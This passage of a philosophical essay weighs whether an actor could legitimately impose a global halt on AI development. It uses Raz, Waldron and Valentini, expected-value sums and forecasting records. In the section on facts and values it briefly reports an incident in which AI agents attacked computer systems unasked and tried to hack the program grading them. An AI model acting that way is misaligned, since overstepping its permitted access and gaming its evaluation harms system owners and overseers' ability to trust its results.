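A gain in life expectancy does not by itself make a gamble worth taking. Bostrom observes that few people would toss a coin to double their remaining years or die immediately. When he adds this caution to his model, the best launch date moves later. He also counts only people who are already alive, and leaves future generations to later work. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, classes the paper as AI accelerationism, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* uses a comparable calculation but arrives at a much lower figure, finding that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. Its author adds that selfish people who value their own survival should accept a higher risk.

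Other opponents of delay think the danger is small or imaginary. The title of Mindplex's critical review, *Sorry Mr. Yudkowsky, we'll build it and everything will be fine* (2025), fairly summarizes this attitude. Politicians and chip makers also appeal to national rivalry. The Chinese business article *五个男人的一台“AI末日”戏* (roughly, "Five men in one 'AI doomsday' play"; Huxiu, 2026) describes Donald Trump telephoning Jensen Huang, the head of chip maker Nvidia, while Huang was on stage at a conference in Los Angeles. Trump said that talk of AI escaping control was a hoax and that China would be happiest if the United States slowed down. Huang agreed and promised not to let that happen.

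Bostrom's argument fits the service test much better than Trump's. People in every country have reason to want cures for their diseases, so someone who speeds up AI to provide cures can claim to act on reasons his subjects already have. Trump's reason is to keep China behind, which is a reason for Americans but not for researchers at a laboratory in Shanghai.

### The skeptics

The skeptics' main text is *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. They object to treating AI as something like a separate species, as both utopians and doomsayers often do. They think AI is a tool that people can keep under control without drastic policies, and that drastic policies aimed at superintelligence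 would make things worse if AI turns out to be normal.

In November 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan restated their position with Rishi Bommasani in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. The three call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think people and organisations change more slowly than the technology, and that this will set the pace of its effects on society. A new drug, for example, still has to go through clinical trials however quickly an AI discovers it. They accuse many AI executives of ignoring such bottlenecks, and say some of the industry's strongest critics make the same mistake when they treat slower progress in AI capabilities as the main way to keep society safe. They prefer a broad set of defences, and regard resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, as the most neglected.

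They also doubt that AI can yet take over AI research. AI has made rapid progress on tasks where success is easy to check, but when Kapoor and colleagues had AI agents conduct open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. The researchers plan to repeat the test with better models, so further progress could change their minds on this point.

A skeptic of this kind thinks that pessimists overestimate the danger and that accelerationists overestimate how soon the benefits will arrive. If trials and hospitals limit how fast new drugs reach patients, delaying the AI that discovers them causes fewer deaths than Bostrom's figures imply. A short halt would then be less harmful than accelerationists believe. The skeptic mainly objects to the actor that imposes the halt, because it would have the power to control everyone else's technology even if the danger was not real.

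### Between the camps

Many people who want slower progress do not want a halt. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called on developers to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, when studying the safety of the available models was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Now, he thinks, an extra year or two of work on current models could greatly reduce the risk. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He believes that authoritarian states must not build it first, that its benefits are great and that developers can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this.

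In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies ask the US government to support international work on the tools needed to slow automated AI development. They leave open whether anyone should use those tools yet. Venkatesh Rao (2026) sums up an accelerationist version of this position with the slogan "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI" in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*.

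In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) of the forecasting group AI Futures Project thinks Amodei does not go far enough. He believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he would pause AI research as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would restart development, but only as fast as necessary to stay ahead.

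Critics ask whose interests such proposals serve. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) points out that Amodei's company is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Huxiu accuses both sides of self-interest, including Nvidia, which profits from every new data center. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Scott Alexander (2026) replies that experts without ties to the companies are just as worried, and that the executives gave the same warnings before they had companies to promote.

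Alexander's reply is a good answer to the charge that the danger is a marketing device, but it does not settle whether a leading company should decide how everyone responds to it. Such a company could sincerely fear AI and still prefer the kind of slowdown that preserves its lead, and an order based on that preference would violate Raz's dependence thesis.

### How experts came to disagree

The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to find out why informed people's estimates of AI risk differ so much. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) describes the institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The tournament revealed large disagreements between specialists and generalist forecasters, so in April and May 2023 the institute brought some of those who disagreed together to work on their differences.

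The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports on 22 participants in two groups. The concerned group, all specialists, gave a median estimate of 20% for an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100. The skeptical group, mostly forecasters with strong records, gave 0.12%. They discussed each other's arguments and looked for questions about events before 2030 whose answers would most change their minds. Neither group moved far towards the other. Learning the answer to one of the best questions they found would, on average, close only about 5% of the gap, or one percentage point out of twenty.

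The journalist Dylan Matthews, in a report that Ethical Psychology reproduced, concluded that neither unequal information nor lack of exposure to other views explains the disagreement, because so much contact should then have changed people's views more. This seems right for the people who took part, but the institute chose them because they disagreed, and a group of 22 is too small to show how persistent the dispute is among researchers in general. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg 2025), the version published in *Risk Analysis*, has a modest subtitle about "the limits of adversarial collaboration".

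The two groups agreed much more about the distant future. When asked about the next thousand years and a wider range of harms, including major falls in population and very low well-being, the skeptics gave a median estimate of 30% and the concerned group 40%. Much of their disagreement is therefore about when AI becomes dangerous. That matters a great deal for a halt, because stopping AI for five years now would do little about a danger that arrives in three centuries.

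Larger surveys show that worry about AI is common among researchers. Alexander reports a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 people who had presented papers at major AI conferences, most of them academics without company ties. More than half thought there was at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and 72% wanted more priority for safety research. Tim Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping development at the frontier. That result groups Amodei with Yudkowsky, although Amodei opposes a stop and Yudkowsky would accept nothing less. Neither survey shows how many researchers would want one actor to impose a halt on everyone.

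### Facts, values and the burden of proof

The dispute is partly about facts, such as whether developers can control systems more capable than themselves, how soon such systems will arrive, and whether a few years of safety research would help. New evidence could settle some of these questions, but people can draw different conclusions from the same event. Amodei describes an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems without being asked to and tried to hack the program grading them. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but he worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same flaws could take over the entire internet. A skeptic can accept his account of the incident and conclude instead that the world needs better computer security.

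Two people who agreed about every probability could still disagree about the halt because they differ about what matters. Bostrom notes that if future generations count, and not only people now alive, even very long delays can be worthwhile when they lower the risk of extinction. People also differ in how much they care about years far in the future, how much risk they will accept for a large gain, and whether helping the worst-off should come first.

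They could also disagree about who has to prove what. In Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a reviewer objects that Yudkowsky and Soares support an extraordinary claim with thought experiments and unexamined premises rather than the extraordinary evidence it requires. Jakub Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, thinks key parts of their case remain open. Pessimists would put the burden of proof on the people who build the technology, just as an engineer has to show that a bridge will stand before opening it. Irving's title suggests why they won't wait for better evidence, since he thinks the decisive evidence may come too late to use.

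Both rules are familiar and defensible. We ask for strong evidence before we believe in a new particle and before we let a company sell a new drug. The dispute is partly about which of these cases the halt resembles, and a better forecast would not resolve that.

### A worked example

A simple sum shows how much these differences matter. Let *p* be the chance of catastrophe if nobody imposes a halt, *r* the share of that risk that the halt would remove, and *L* the loss if catastrophe happens. Let *D* be the cost of delay and *T* the harm that the halting actor may do with its power. The halt then does more good than harm if

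$$p \times r \times L > D + T$$

Suppose *L* is 100, which stands for the death of everyone alive, and the halt removes half the risk, so *r* is 0.5. Let *D* be 2 and *T* be 5. These numbers are invented. About 0.75% of the world's population dies each year, so if AI would otherwise have prevented all of those deaths, *D* = 2 represents a halt of a little over two and a half years. *T* = 5 could represent a one-in-ten chance that the halt starts a war that kills half of humanity. The halt does more good than harm only if 50 × *p* is greater than *D* + *T*, which is 7, so *p* has to be above 14%.

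The table uses these values of *r*, *L* and *T* throughout. The probabilities for the pessimist and the accelerationist are illustrative, and the others come from the people named.

| Whose estimate | *p* | *D* | Benefit (*p* × *r* × *L*) | Cost (*D* + *T*) | Does the halt come out ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pessimist (illustrative) | 95% | 2 | 47.5 | 7 | Yes |
| Irving | 50% | 2 | 25 | 7 | Yes |
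| Concerned group, Forecasting Research Institute | 20% | 2 | 10 | 7 | Yes |
| Nanda's minimum, The Jerusalem Post | 10% | 2 | 5 | 7 | No |
| An accelerationist facing a ten-year halt (illustrative) | 20% | 7.5 | 10 | 12.5 | No |
| Skeptical group, Forecasting Research Institute | 0.12% | 2 | 0.06 | 7 | No |

The published estimates only approximate *p*, because they cover different periods and outcomes. They also allow for the possibility that governments will step in, whereas *p* assumes that no one imposes a halt. Nanda also gave a minimum ("at least"), and an estimate of 15% would cross the line.

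The pessimist's 95% estimate overwhelmingly supports a short halt, which would pass the service test even if *T* were 45. But the halt would fail if it removed less than about 7% of the risk, which could easily happen if the actor imposing it first built dangerous AI of its own to be able to do so.

A permanent ban is harder to defend. In Bostrom's simplest model, a person who never gets superintelligence lives 40 more years instead of 1,400, and so loses 97% of what a successful launch would bring. That makes *D* about 97. Even if the ban removed all the risk and the halting actor did no harm, *p* would have to exceed 97%, and the pessimist puts it at only 95%. To defend a permanent ban, this pessimist has to doubt that AI would bring such long lives or count future people as well as those now alive.

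Counting future people makes *L* much larger. If a catastrophe would also prevent future lives worth 99 times as much as everyone now living, *L* rises to 10,000. With *D* and *T* unchanged, the break-even point falls from 14% to 0.14%. The skeptical group's 0.12% is still slightly too low to justify the halt, but a skeptic who moved to 0.2% would have to support it.

*T* should rise as well, which weakens what looks like an overwhelming case for halting. If the future is worth that much, a halting actor that never gives up its power could ruin it too. Suppose there is a 1% chance of this happening, and that it would halve the future's value. This adds 50 to *T* and raises the break-even point to about 1.1%. When *L* is very large, a few years of delay hardly matter. The case for halting then depends almost entirely on whether the halt prevents more permanent disasters than it causes, and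 nobody has a reliable estimate of either number.

Amodei would object to the sum for another reason. He thinks it is a mistake to picture AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on how carefully people build it. On this view, the halting actor must show that a halt is better than building AI more carefully, which is harder than showing that it is better than doing nothing. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an agreed slowdown would remove 40% of the risk and that *D* and *T* both equal 1. If *p* is 20%, the halt has a net benefit of 3 and the slowdown has one of 6, so the halt is better than doing nothing but worse than the slowdown. The halt is better than the slowdown only when *p* is above 50%.

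### Each person's own reasons

The sum only approximates Raz's test, because it adds everybody's gains and losses together. Raz asks about each person separately, and the answer can vary. Bostrom points out that people who are old, sick or poor have reason to want superintelligence sooner than healthy and comfortable people do.

Suppose a halt lasts ten years and 100 now stands for the loss of one person's own life. A patient with two years to live will almost certainly die before the halt ends, so *D* is close to 100 for her. The halt removes only half the risk, so its benefit to her can't exceed 50, and no value of *p* would make it serve her interests. A healthy 20-year-old has less than a 1% chance of dying in those ten years. With *T* at 5, the halt serves his interests if *p* is above about 11%. A total for the whole population would hide this difference, and it might well favour the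 halt because healthy people far outnumber dying ones.

The patient has reasons beyond her own interests, though, since she may have grandchildren whom she has no right to endanger for the sake of a cure. A halt could therefore serve her in Raz's sense while shortening her life. How much weight she should give to their safety against her own survival is a moral question that she can't settle by arithmetic.

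The sum also compares a world with the halt to a world without it, whereas the service test compares obeying with judging for oneself. A laboratory director who had already closed her training program would gain nothing by obeying, even if the halt saved the world. Some reasons also do not work like costs and benefits. A government that has promised its citizens a vote on AI has a reason to keep the promise, and it still has that reason when the sum slightly favours breaking it.

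### The same justification for forcing development forward

An accelerationist could use the argument for the halting actor almost word for word. Suppose governments have agreed to halt AI for ten years, and an actor with a decisive lead, which sincerely claims to serve humanity, orders them to lift the ban. It tells them that they already have reason to cure their citizens' diseases, that each is afraid to be the only one to leave the agreement, and that it judges the danger better than they do.

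The sum works for this actor too. Forcing development forward does more good than harm if *D*, the cost of the delay that it ends, is greater than the risk it adds plus the harm it may do:

$$D > p \times r \times L + T$$

For a ten-year halt, *D* is about 7.5 if AI would prevent all ordinary deaths. With the other figures unchanged, the forcing actor comes out ahead if *p* is below 5%, and the halting actor only if *p* is above 25%. Someone who accepts the skeptical group's 0.12% and Bostrom's hopes for medicine should therefore welcome an actor that breaks the ban by force. A skeptic who agrees with Kapoor and colleagues that hospitals and clinical trials limit the benefits would put *D* much lower, and should then reject both actors.

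Between 5% and 25%, neither actor would do more good than harm by overriding others' decisions, because *T* counts against both. Nanda's minimum of 10% and the concerned group's 20% both fall in this range. At most one of the two actors can pass the test, since the benefit of the halt and the loss from delay cannot each exceed the other. But each can sincerely claim to be the one that passes, and each will support the claim with its own estimates.

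Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, finds a similar likeness between two existing proposals in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). One comes from a technology entrepreneur who openly wants to dominate, and the other from Scott Alexander, whose tone is careful and reluctant. As Buterin describes it, Alexander wants the good companies to build very powerful AI as far ahead of everyone else as they can, then work on making it safe and release it at the last possible moment. Buterin thinks the two plans are basically the same, since each holds that powerful AI is dangerous, that "we are the good guys", and that we should therefore build it first. The halting actor has probably done the same, since it needs a decisive lead before it can stop anyone. Until it has that lead, its rivals can distinguish it from an accelerationist by little except its promise about what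 it will do when it wins.

Forcing AI development forward differs from halting it in two ways. Competition already pushes developers forward, so a forcing actor has less of a coordination problem to solve than a halting actor, unless a treaty is holding everyone back. A halt is also easier to undo, since governments can restart AI research after ten years but cannot reverse human extinction. Other things being equal, this is a good reason to prefer a mistaken halt to a mistaken launch. But it is weaker than it looks, because deaths during the halt are also irreversible, and an actor strong enough to stop the whole world may also be strong enough to keep the halt going after the reasons for it no longer hold.

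## Whether the dispute about AI risk is the kind of disagreement that matters

Waldron's argument applies to people who have thought about a question in good faith and want the right answer. The halting actor could avoid it in several ways. If its opponents were only protecting their investments, it could ignore what they say about the danger. If the dispute were purely about facts, it could propose that the best-informed people settle it. If one camp had clearly judged AI better than the others, that camp would start to resemble the doctor in Raz's theory, whose patient does well to obey.

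### When a disagreement is reasonable

John Rawls gave the best-known account of how sensible people come to disagree. In *Political Liberalism* (1993) he lists several "burdens of judgment", difficulties that careful people meet on any hard question. The evidence may be complex and point both ways. People who agree about which considerations are relevant may still weigh them differently. Most concepts are vague and have hard cases. People's experience of life, which is different for everyone, affects how they read evidence and rank values. There are often different kinds of moral considerations on both sides. Finally, no society has room for every value, so its members have to choose between things they have good reason to want.

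AI risk involves all of these. The evidence comes from systems much weaker than the ones pessimists fear. "Catastrophe" is vague. Suppose AI ran the economy well and people lived comfortably but no longer decided anything important. Some pessimists would call that a catastrophe, and some accelerationists would call it a success. Experience also affects how people read evidence. A security engineer who has spent years watching people break into supposedly safe systems will read a worrying test result differently from a doctor whose patients died waiting for a drug.

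An essay from the Niskanen Center, an American think tank, infers from these burdens that people who reason well about their evidence can reach dramatically different conclusions without being at fault. This applies to factual assumptions as well as moral ones. The essay also argues that people often fail to recognise a reasonable disagreement when they are in one, because they find it hard to understand a perspective so unlike their own. That may be why so many people in the AI dispute find the other camps absurd.

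Philosophers differ on how strict the standard of reasonableness should be. Waldron asks for little more than good faith. In *Justice, Disagreement, and Democracy*, the political theorist Laura Valentini counts a view about justice as reasonable if it is broadly consistent with equal respect for persons and does not rest on an obvious factual error. Defending slavery fails the first condition, and believing the Earth is flat fails the second. She admits that judgements about what is reasonable are partly moral, so people will dispute them as well.

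The main positions on AI pass even this stricter test, although some versions of them fail. It is an obvious factual error to say that AI still cannot do original mathematics, and anyone who would gladly let machines replace humanity, no matter who died in the process, does not respect other people as equals. But the dispute would continue even if nobody held these views.

Pessimists might try to dismiss far more of their opponents as unreasonable. Valentini treats life and bodily integrity as basic rights that no majority may override. If building superintelligence would kill everyone, a vote to build it looks as unreasonable as a vote for slavery. But a defender of slavery knows that slaves are not free, whereas an accelerationist does not believe that everyone will die. As long as the accelerationist is not obviously wrong about this, their view remains reasonable. If AI systems repeatedly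 escaped from well-designed controls, people who had reasonably doubted the danger in 2026 would need a new argument for their doubts to remain reasonable.

Raz holds that if disagreement matters to political authority at all, it matters whether or not it is reasonable. The philosopher David Enoch, one of the critics Waldron answered in 2006, agrees. The town deciding about fluoride shows why this is plausible. A resident who thinks fluoride is a plot to control people's minds is unreasonable, but he drinks the same water as everyone else, and the town needs a way to decide that does not wait for his consent. He can also vote without anyone first examining his reasons.

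Estlund reserves the word "reasonable" for disagreement that can defeat a claim to authority, and calls disagreement as such "brute". The distinction matters to one of Waldron's two complaints, that nobody can identify the better judge in terms the others can accept. If only cranks rejected the halting actor's credentials, it would have answered that complaint as well as anyone could. Waldron's other complaint is that people have a right to share in decisions that bind them, and people with foolish opinions have that right too. Showing that some of its critics are unreasonable therefore wouldn't help the halting actor answer this second complaint.

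On Waldron's account, the parties must also want a common decision. In *Disagreement and Response*, Waldron (2006) says that he should have explained this condition more fully in his book, and compares it to the game theorists' Battle of the Sexes. A couple wants to spend the evening together, but one would rather go to the opera and the other to a boxing match. Suppose each gives 3 points to attending their favourite event together, 2 to attending the other event together, and 1 to spending the evening apart. Each will then accept the other's choice rather than go alone.

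Waldron's exception is John Brown, the American abolitionist. Brown would cooperate with his fellow citizens on many matters, but on slavery he preferred to risk acting alone. Other opponents of slavery complied with a political settlement that kept it. Waldron concludes that his claims about coordination hold only relative to each person's views.

A convinced pessimist resembles Brown. If she puts the chance of catastrophe at 95%, she has almost no reason to prefer a joint decision to race over acting alone. Someone who puts it at 5% may well accept a decision she dislikes to keep institutions she will need for other things. Waldron's case for a common procedure is therefore weakest for the people most likely to impose a halt, though most of the people they would command would still rather decide together.

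### Commercial interest and motivated reasoning

Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes a remark in The Economist that some of the grandest claims about AI may be made "with at least one eye on marketing". People have reputations to protect as well as profits. A researcher who has spent twenty years warning of catastrophe, or dismissing it, would find it painful to be wrong.

For Waldron, a disagreement is in bad faith when a view that looks reasonable is a cover for self-interest or class interest. He thinks it is usually a mistake to see political disagreement this way. One check is whether people who don't stand to profit hold the same view, and in the AI dispute some do on every side. An accelerationist with a sick child, for example, has a reason to want faster progress that is unrelated to share prices. Evidence of bad faith can discredit a particular executive, but each camp would still have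 honest people to make its case.

Motivated reasoning is harder to deal with because people who reason this way are sincere. Rawls accepts that prejudice, self-interest and wilfulness cause a great deal of political disagreement, but he leaves them off his list of the burdens of judgment and does not count the disagreement they cause as reasonable. The two kinds of disagreement are hard to tell apart. A developer who trusts her safety plan may be letting her hopes influence how she reads the evidence, or she may know her system better than her critics do.

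It would be unwise to disqualify people because they have hopes or fears about the outcome. That test would exclude patients who want cures and parents who fear for their children, although they have the most at stake. It would also exclude the halting actor, which has a stronger interest in believing that a halt is necessary than almost anyone it commands, because the halt would preserve its own lead.

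### Facts or justice

Valentini's main distinction is between thin and thick disagreement. In a thin disagreement about justice, people make conflicting claims but agree about what would make those claims true. In a thick disagreement, they also disagree about what would make the claims true.

Valentini imagines a country whose citizens all believe policies are just if they maximise average well-being. They may still quarrel over a tax on the rich, but only because they disagree about its effects. She compares this to a quarrel over whether Bob has flu or glandular fever. Both sides know finding a virus in Bob's blood would settle the matter, so they can agree to ask a doctor. In a real country, one citizen thinks a policy is just if God commands it, while a neighbour thinks it is just if it makes people better off. The believer would consult a priest and the neighbour might consult an economist.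 They cannot agree on an expert because they disagree about what an expert would need to know.

Valentini illustrates thin disagreement with friends who are splitting a long restaurant bill and have each reached a different but plausible figure. Their film is about to start, so they have no time to argue. One of them, Jacopo, has an outstanding record in arithmetic. They should pay what he says, and it would be silly to vote. If political disagreements were also thin and experts could resolve them, she thinks, there would be little reason to insist on democracy for its own sake.

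Democracy might still be useful. Experts might abuse their power, and dividing it among all citizens might protect justice better. Or knowledge might be spread evenly through the population, in which case a majority could be more reliable than any one person. But democracy would then be only a means, and people could replace it if they found a better one.

Valentini considers the objection that political decisions matter far more than a restaurant bill. She replies that higher stakes do not weaken the reason to rely on whoever is most likely to be right. Another objection is that patients may refuse a doctor's advice, so citizens should be free to refuse an expert's. She answers that a patient's health is the patient's own business, while injustice affects other people. Both replies support the halting actor's case, because the stakes in AI are very high and a laboratory that endangers other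 people is very unlike a patient who declines an operation.

Much of the AI dispute also looks thin. Pessimists and skeptics agree on what would count as an AI system escaping control and killing people, but disagree about whether it will happen. A pessimist and an accelerationist may both want everyone to live a long and healthy life, and differ only over whether a halt makes that more likely. If they disagreed about nothing else, then on Valentini's view the people left without a vote would have lost a useful tool, but not something justice guarantees them.

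Even so, the halting actor could not simply take charge. An actor able to close every laboratory in the world could also use that power for its own ends, and this risk is one of Valentini's reasons for dividing power even when experts exist. The halting actor would also have to show that it was the Jacopo of the group.

The dispute becomes thick when people ask what to do about the danger. Suppose every camp accepted that superintelligence had a 5% chance of killing everyone and would otherwise cure most diseases. Someone who gives full weight to future generations would probably halt development, since counting future people lowered the break-even probability from 14% to 0.14% in the worked example above. Someone who thinks that only people now alive have claims on us might go ahead. A libertarian who believes that nobody may expose others to a risk of death without their consent, and that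 nobody may close a peaceful business by force, would have to decide which principle matters more here. A religious believer might say that people should not make minds greater than their own, whatever the odds.

The dispute over acceptable risk is about what would make a decision just, so no forecast would settle it. Valentini argues that when a disagreement is both thick and reasonable, a state that simply imposes one side's view fails to treat the others as people who can reason for themselves. In her view, justice then requires giving everyone an equal say. She prefers majority rule to a lottery because majority rule adopts the view that most people find justified, whereas a lottery might pick one that hardly anybody holds. Her argument therefore supports Waldron's objection on the question of acceptable risk.

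How much the thick questions matter depends on how large the danger is. Valentini notes that atheists and Catholics can agree, for different reasons, that torturing prisoners is unjust. Similarly, if everyone believed that the next AI system would almost certainly kill them, nearly every moral view would favour stopping it, though for different reasons. If everyone believed that the danger was zero, the libertarian and the person who cares about future generations would both let the laboratories continue. Values make the most difference when the estimated danger is between these extremes, as it is in many published estimates.

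Experts could estimate the danger, and citizens could decide how much of it to accept. The halting actor does both, although its technical knowledge helps only with the estimate.

Even the factual questions are hard to settle in time. In Valentini's example, Jacopo's friends can check his sum the next day and pay each other back. But the clearest proof that an AI system could kill everyone would come only after it had done so. Pessimists and skeptics may therefore agree perfectly about what would prove one of them right and still have no way to find out before they must decide. This does little to support the case for a vote, though. Jacopo's friends defer to him partly because their film is about to start, and a deadline is a reason to defer to whoever has the best record, provided that somebody has one.

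### When equally good judges disagree

Suppose Jacopo is away, and two of the friends, Ana and Ben, have equally good records in arithmetic. Ana thinks each person owes £43, and Ben thinks each owes £45. Philosophers call Ana and Ben epistemic peers because they have the same evidence and are equally good at judging it. Valentini's example resembles one that the philosopher David Christensen used in 2007 to discuss what peers should do when they disagree.

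On the conciliatory view, which Christensen defends, Ana and Ben should both become less sure. One of them has made a mistake, and before they check, Ana has no independent reason to think it was Ben. On the strictest version, she should regard both answers as equally likely to be right. On the steadfast view, how they should respond depends on how well each of them reasoned. If Ana added up the bill correctly, she may keep her answer, because Ben's mistake gives her no reason to abandon it.

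Each view has a well-known difficulty. The conciliatory view seems to require people to give up almost every controversial belief, including the conciliatory view itself, since able philosophers reject it. Ana would be right to follow the steadfast view, but it is of little practical use to Ben, who also feels sure he added correctly.

Manne and Sobel (2014) describe a case that suits the halting actor better. Two people disagree about the way to grandmother's house, and one of them is right and has better grounds for her opinion. She does not have to toss a coin or take turns choosing. When mere preferences clash, however, Manne and Sobel think that an impartial solution is usually appropriate. Views about acceptable risk fall between these cases, because they are more serious than a taste for opera over boxing, but nobody can check them against a map as they could a route.

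Conciliation could change the case for a halt a great deal. Take the estimates of 20% and 0.12% from the concerned and skeptical groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration. If the two groups were peers and gave each other equal weight, they could take the ordinary average, which is about 10%. But many forecasters prefer to average the logarithms of the odds, because this takes very small probabilities more seriously. For two probabilities *p* and *q*, the combined odds are

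$$\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{q}{1-q}}$$

which gives a probability of about 1.7% here. Both results are below the 14% at which the halt broke even in the worked example. If a pessimist at 95% met the skeptical group halfway, the ordinary average would be about 48% and the other average about 13%. The halt would then pass or fail depending on a choice of formula, and the two sides could disagree about that too.

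In practice, neither group changed its view much. They may have been steadfast, or they may not have regarded each other as peers. A steadfast actor could keep its own estimate and go ahead with the halt. But a careful skeptic could also be steadfast, so steadfastness gives the actor no way to persuade her. The actor needs evidence that its judgment is better than hers, and the obvious source is people's past predictions.

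### Who has predicted AI best

The writer Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with what AI had achieved over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. The leaders of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic. Todd found that their six-month predictions would have been good forecasts if given six to 18 months to come true. These results count against the view that a commercial interest makes a forecast worthless.

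Some forecasts greatly underestimated AI progress. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve an unsolved mathematical problem of the stature of the Millennium Prize problems. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved such a problem in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. He had put the chance of this by December 2027 at 7%. He had also predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. Todd scored the forecasts informally and chose which to include, but he counted his own failures, and more systematic studies reach similar conclusions.

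The largest of these is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which 169 experts and superforecasters answered 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on the 38 questions with known answers, four of which concerned tests of AI. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
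|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On each of the four questions, the experts gave the actual outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. Someone who had trusted both groups equally should now trust the experts more about AI progress. A sensible estimate is that the evidence favours the experts by a few to one. The figure would be about 65 to 1 if the four results were independent, but they are far from independent, since one general surprise about language models could explain them all.

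The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as nuclear weapons and the price of hydrogen. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that continued the current trend, partly because many questions were about slow-moving trends or unlikely events that did not occur. The median of everyone's forecasts did not clearly beat the rule either, but taking it improved accuracy a great deal, which slightly supports pooling many judgements instead of relying on one actor's.

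*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an earlier experiment that produced a similar pattern. From 2021 to 2023, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt tracked forecasts of AI test scores. Professional superforecasters underestimated progress by the widest margin. By the second year the machine-learning researchers' forecasts had improved, but the superforecasters' were still too low.

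Experts have also made large mistakes since then. In the survey for the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best score on a hard programming test to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. A model scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

Superforecasters have begun to catch up with experts in how large an impact they expect from AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a panel that rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale with credit cards at 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. In nine months the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, which halved the gap. So people do change their minds about AI when they see what it can do. But the two groups' attitudes still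 differed, even though they expected impacts of similar size. About 70% of superforecasters expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5% of experts.

These results count against skeptics who expected AI to improve slowly. They do little to support pessimists over accelerationists, because both expected it to improve quickly. *AI 2027*, a pessimistic scenario in which AI advances to superintelligence within a few years, has one of the better records. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress was running at 65% of the pace they had predicted, and they later raised this to about 75%. But company leaders who oppose a halt also did well. Skeptics who expect fast progress in AI but slow change in society can point out that, as Todd says, AI has not yet had large effects on economic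 output or employment.

Predicting what AI can do also differs from predicting how it will affect people. Someone in 1900 might have correctly forecast the sales of motor cars without knowing how many people they would kill. To estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe, a forecaster also has to judge whether developers can control very capable systems, how well other people would defend themselves, and how governments would react. In the tournament, participants' accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks. The Forecasting Research Institute concludes that short-term accuracy so far is limited evidence of whose views on those risks to believe.

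*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends using near-term accuracy to decide how much weight to give each type of forecaster on longer-range questions. This is sensible for questions such as when AI will be able to do most office work, but the tournament's result is a reason not to extend it to extinction. That reason is not conclusive, because skill at predicting things like hydrogen prices may have obscured a link that holds for AI alone. Even a perfect link would leave the thick questions open, since a person can forecast every test score correctly and still have terrible judgement about whose lives to risk.

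A halt also requires a harder kind of forecast. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, distinguishes ordinary forecasts from conditional ones, which predict what will happen if some event occurs, and from causal ones, which predict what that event would cause. AI systems now match the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. But about a year earlier, when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions, the systems did significantly worse. Alexander also considers AI an anomaly because the best forecasters keep underestimating it. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year.

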